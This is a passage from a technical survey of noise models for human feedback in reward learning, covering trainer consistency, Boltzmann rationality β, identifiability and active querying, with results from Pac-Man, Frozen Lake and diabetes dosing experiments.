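Erskine and colleagues give each trainer's C a probability distribution to capture the uncertainty that a single estimate leaves out. They update this distribution together with the probabilities that each action is optimal. To do this they use variational inference, which uses a product of simpler distributions to approximate a joint distribution that is too complicated to calculate.

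The prior for C is a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which is equivalent to having already seen 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones from each trainer. Each new label adds fractions to the two counts. For example, if an action has a 70% chance of being optimal, a "right" label adds 0.7 to the correct count and 0.3 to the wrong one.

This prior gives the agent a sensible starting point when labels are scarce, but it makes the agent slow to recognise a bad trainer. Even if the agent knew every optimal action, its estimate of consistency for a trainer with C = 0.3 would be 0.6 after 100 labels and would fall below one half only after 200.

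In Pac-Man, Erskine and colleagues varied the true C of a single trainer between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent that estimated C did well at every value, while the agent that assumed 0.8 did poorly when the true value was lower. But when the true value was 0.8, the agent that assumed it did better. A designer who can measure C beforehand should therefore use the measured value instead of having the agent estimate it.

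Erskine and colleagues also let the agent choose which actions to ask about. After each game, it calculates the probability that each action it took was optimal and requests labels on the most uncertain ones. Ordinary entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is highest at a probability of 50%. With four actions, however, complete ignorance means 25% each, so they rescale the probability before calculating the entropy:

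$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/(N-1)}$$

where N is the number of actions. At N = 4, an action with p = 25% has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, and one with p = 50% has 0.81 bits.

They compared this rule with asking about random actions. In the grid-world games, four simulated trainers had consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. One of the games, Frozen Lake, requires the agent to cross ice without falling into a hole, and the harder maps force it through narrow gaps. In another test, the agent chose insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes, using labels from five trainers. The table gives the area under the learning curve for the games (larger means faster learning) and the percentage of time the patients spent in the healthy blood-sugar range.

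| Task | No feedback | Random questions | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, random map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Diabetes, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Diabetes, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
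| Diabetes, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Choosing which questions to ask helped most in tasks with few routes to success. Erskine and colleagues suggest that in open tasks like Taxi, several acceptable actions share the probability, so the agent can be uncertain about an action even when the answer doesn't matter. Assuming that each state has only one optimal action makes this worse. If Left and Up are equally good and each has a 50% chance of being the single optimal action, both keep an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the agent keeps asking about them.

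This way of choosing questions could also distort the estimate of C when the trainers are human. The simulated trainers were as accurate on close calls as on obvious ones. If people make most of their mistakes on close calls, an agent that asks mainly about those will get poor labels and underestimate how accurate its trainers are on obvious ones.

### Telling C from 1 − C

As shown earlier, swapping C for 1 − C and "optimal" for "not optimal" can leave the probability of every label unchanged. The prior used by Erskine and colleagues resolves this ambiguity by favouring the interpretation in which trainers are usually right. Reward from the environment can also resolve it by giving the agent independent evidence about which actions are good.

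A third possibility, which works only with more than two actions, is to assume that each state has exactly one optimal action. Suppose a trainer with C = 0.8 labels each of four actions ten times and makes the average number of mistakes. Left gets eight "right" labels and the others get two each. If Left is optimal, 32 of the 40 labels are correct. For C = 0.2 to fit the labels equally well, Up, Right and Down would all have to be optimal, which the assumption rules out. If Up is the only optimal action, the best-fitting value is C = 0.5, which makes the labels about 2,200 times less likely than if Left is optimal and C is 0.8. With only two actions, "Left is optimal and C is 0.8" and "Up is optimal and C is 0.2" fit equally well.

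A tie for the best action can bring the ambiguity back. Suppose Left and Up are both optimal and get eight "right" labels each. An agent that allows only one optimal action can fit the labels equally well by choosing Left with C = 0.65 or Right with C = 0.35. The single-optimum assumption, which was meant to identify a good trainer, then cannot distinguish one of the best actions from one of the worst.

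The same ambiguity arises with comparisons from several trainers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each trainer k a coefficient $\alpha_k$ that works like β but can be negative:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(a) - R(b))\big)$$

Here R is the learned reward for a stretch of behaviour. Training should give reliable trainers a positive coefficient, random ones a coefficient near zero and consistently reversed ones a negative coefficient. The trainers do not need to judge the same pairs. However, reversing the signs of R and every coefficient leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, and an agent with the reversed reward would seek the behaviour it should avoid.

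Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable trainers outnumber reversed ones. Their learned reward starts at zero everywhere, and at that point all trainers have equal influence, so the majority determines the reward's initial direction. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time. If most trainers had the same false belief, the method would presumably learn to reverse the answers of those who were right.

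*BA-DPO* (2026) estimates how strongly each labeler favors one group of responses over another, beyond what the shared reward explains. The labelers' choices determine only how these biases differ from person to person, because adding the same amount to everyone's bias and subtracting it from the reward for responses in the first group changes no prediction. This method therefore also can't detect a bias that all the labelers share.

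### β and the units of value

Choices identify only the product of β and the value gap. A trainer who prefers Left to Right in 98.2% of comparisons could have β = 1 with a gap of 4, or β = 0.1 with a gap of 40, and more comparisons would not distinguish the two cases. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers players' rewards from their moves in competitive games, describes the same problem using a temperature, the inverse of β. Assuming the wrong temperature produces rewards on the wrong scale.

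This is why, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, estimating β requires a calibration task with known rewards. A designer can instead fix the scale of the rewards, for instance by setting the gap between the best and worst actions to 1. The fitted β then measures the trainer's accuracy relative to that range, and a task with a different range needs a new estimate. Ghosal and colleagues mention that a designer could also fit β without known rewards by averaging over candidate reward functions. The scale then comes from the choice of candidates. If the reward gaps in every candidate were ten times as large, the fitted β would be a tenth as large.

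Language model developers can use an existing reward model's scores as the scale. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) divides the difference between two scores by a temperature and applies the logistic function. It fits one temperature per scorer on 11,026 comparisons, then tests the predictions on 11,535 others. The inverse of this temperature serves as β, but it reflects the quality of the scores as well as the labelers' consistency. If a reward model scored responses badly, even careful labelers' choices would look random relative to its scores, and their β would appear low.

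Knowing β isn't enough to determine the whole reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers an observer who knows β and sees exactly how often a Boltzmann-rational person takes each action in each state. This observer can't detect two kinds of change to the rewards. One, called potential shaping, adds reward for entering a state and takes back the equivalent amount on leaving it. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Neither changes the differences in value between the actions in a state, which the observer can still infer.

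If the noise also varies from one response to the next, comparisons reveal even less. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response's perceived value a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, so the paper adds two absolute thresholds, or anchors, and uses the probability that each response exceeds them. Suppose a response's perceived value exceeds 5 points 84% of the time and 8 points half the time. Half of a normal distribution lies above its mean, so the mean is 8. About 84% lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is about 3. This method works only if the thresholds mean the same thing for every response.

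### A separate β for each trainer and question

The ratio of two trainers' β values is easier to estimate than either β alone. If one trainer prefers Left to Right 98.2% of the time and another 88%, their log-odds are 4 and 2. If they also value the actions alike, the first trainer's β is twice the second's, whatever units those values are in. *Relatively Rational* uses this to learn the trainers' shared values and relative rationality together from their comparisons.

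Knowing each trainer's β can also help the agent decide whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a less rational trainer is sometimes the better choice. A trainer with β = 4 would prefer Right to Left only once in about 9 million comparisons, so the agent can learn from their answers that Left is better, but almost nothing about how much better. To measure the gap of 4, the agent would learn most from a trainer with β = 0.6, who gets about 8% of these comparisons wrong. The mathematics is the same as for choosing calibration questions.

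Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 trainers, with β between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. The agent learned more accurately when it chose the most informative trainer each time than when it always asked the most rational one. It started with high-β trainers, who quickly showed which features were good or bad, then moved to less rational ones to find out how much each feature mattered. But the agent must know every trainer's β in advance, and if it mistook a biased trainer for a usefully noisy one, it would misjudge how much each feature mattered.

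A trainer's reliability may also depend on the subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, replace each trainer's β with a function of the two stretches of behaviour being compared. The function is highest at the trainer's speciality, and some comparisons fall outside everyone's expertise. They trained PEBBLE, one of the algorithms tested in *B-Pref*, with four simulated specialists on two tasks. The table shows the average final reward over five runs, with standard deviations.

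| How the agent chose trainers and questions | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random trainer, uncertain pairs | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Best trainer for the pair, uncertain pairs | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Best trainer, similar pairs | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Best trainer, uncertain and similar pairs | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the right specialist clearly helped with walking. The gain in balancing a pole is less certain because the results varied so much between runs. Daniels-Koch and Freedman chose the β functions themselves and gave the agent access to them when it picked the best trainer, so the table shows how much an agent could gain from knowing people's expertise, not how to estimate it. They report that early attempts at estimation were challenging. They suggest looking at how much a trainer's answers vary across similar questions, though this would not detect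 a specialist with a consistent false belief.

If β can take any value for each pair, the Boltzmann model can reproduce any error rate below one half. A constant error rate of 22%, for example, corresponds to β = 1.27/g, where g is the value gap. This model therefore includes the fixed-consistency model for comparisons as a special case, and no set of comparisons that favours the better options could rule it out. To learn anything about value gaps, the designer has to limit how β varies, for instance by making it depend only on the trainer or the topic.

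Horter and colleagues restrict β by tying it to a judgement from outside the comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that a labeler's chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and the method then sets

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. They choose both numbers on a validation set in which they know which response is biased. Because D depends on the chosen response, a labeler who avoids a common mistake keeps a high β, while one who makes the mistake on the same question gets a low one.

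Since β stays between 0 and 1, the method can weaken a biased label but never reverse it. By default, three quarters of the labels in the training data favour the biased response. If a pair had three such labels and one correct label, the correct response would get the higher score only if its label's β was more than three times that of each of the others. The language model therefore has to distinguish the two kinds of label well, and it would miss any bias it shares with the labelers.

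### Error rate against value gap

Estimating C and β does not show which noise model is right, because each formula yields a number from almost any data. A more direct test is to plot how often a trainer errs against the value gap. A flat line supports a constant error rate, a fall to zero supports the Boltzmann model, and a fall to a floor above zero supports a mixture of Boltzmann errors and lapses. With lapse rate ℓ, the mixture predicts

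$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{\ell}{2} + \frac{1-\ell}{1+\exp(\beta g)}$$

The table shows the curves for C = 0.8, for β = 1, and for β = 1 with a 10% lapse rate.

| Value gap | Constant error rate | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.005% | 5.0% |

The other two models are limiting cases of the mixture. Setting ℓ to zero gives the Boltzmann model, and letting β grow without limit gives a constant error rate of ℓ/2. A researcher can therefore fit the mixture and check whether the estimates are close to either limit. Easy comparisons determine ℓ and harder ones determine β. For example, an error rate of 5% at a gap of 10 implies a lapse rate of 10%. If the error rate at a gap of 1 is 29%, β is then about 1.

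The test needs pairs with a wide range of known value gaps. These can come from a game small enough for a computer to calculate the value of every action, or from teaching people a reward function before they compare behaviour, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* did. Because the experimenters knew the rewards, they could multiply them by a range of scaling factors, which play the role of β, and see how well each preference model predicted the choices.

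A few dozen comparisons per gap are enough to distinguish a constant error rate from one that falls steeply as the gap widens. At β = 1, the error rate is 38% at a gap of 0.5 and 2% at a gap of 4, so 50 comparisons at each gap would almost certainly reveal the difference. Finding the floor of the error rate takes more data at the widest gaps. If the floor is 5%, 60 comparisons have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. If it is 1%, the same chance requires 300 comparisons. Few experiments ask one person 300 questions with obvious answers, and boredom might raise the lapse rate.

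Researchers also need to plot each person's errors separately. If nine trainers have β = 1 and a tenth always guesses, their pooled errors follow the same curve as those of a single trainer with β = 1 and a 10% lapse rate. The best correction would be to ignore the tenth trainer rather than assume that everyone lapses.

A false belief about some pairs also produces a floor on the error rate. As with ratings, repeating the questions helps separate such beliefs from random errors, if the repeats are far enough apart that the trainer doesn't remember the first answer.

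Labels need a slightly different plot because, in the fixed-consistency model, they depend on whether an action is optimal. The model predicts that the share of "right" labels drops from C to 1 − C once an action is even slightly worse than the best, then stays level. If the trainer instead compared the action's value with a threshold, the share would decline smoothly. Near-optimal actions such as Up are the most useful for this test, since the trainer would reject them 80% of the time under the fixed-consistency model.

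Errors in the measured gaps can make the plot misleading. If researchers sort pairs by an inaccurate learned reward, some pairs with small true gaps end up among those with large measured gaps and raise the error rate there. The curve then looks flatter than it is and may seem to have a floor. As noted earlier, sorting by total reward when people judge by regret has a similar effect. Pairs with the same gap can also differ in difficulty, as the dominated gambles did, so the pairs at each gap should be about equally similar to one another.
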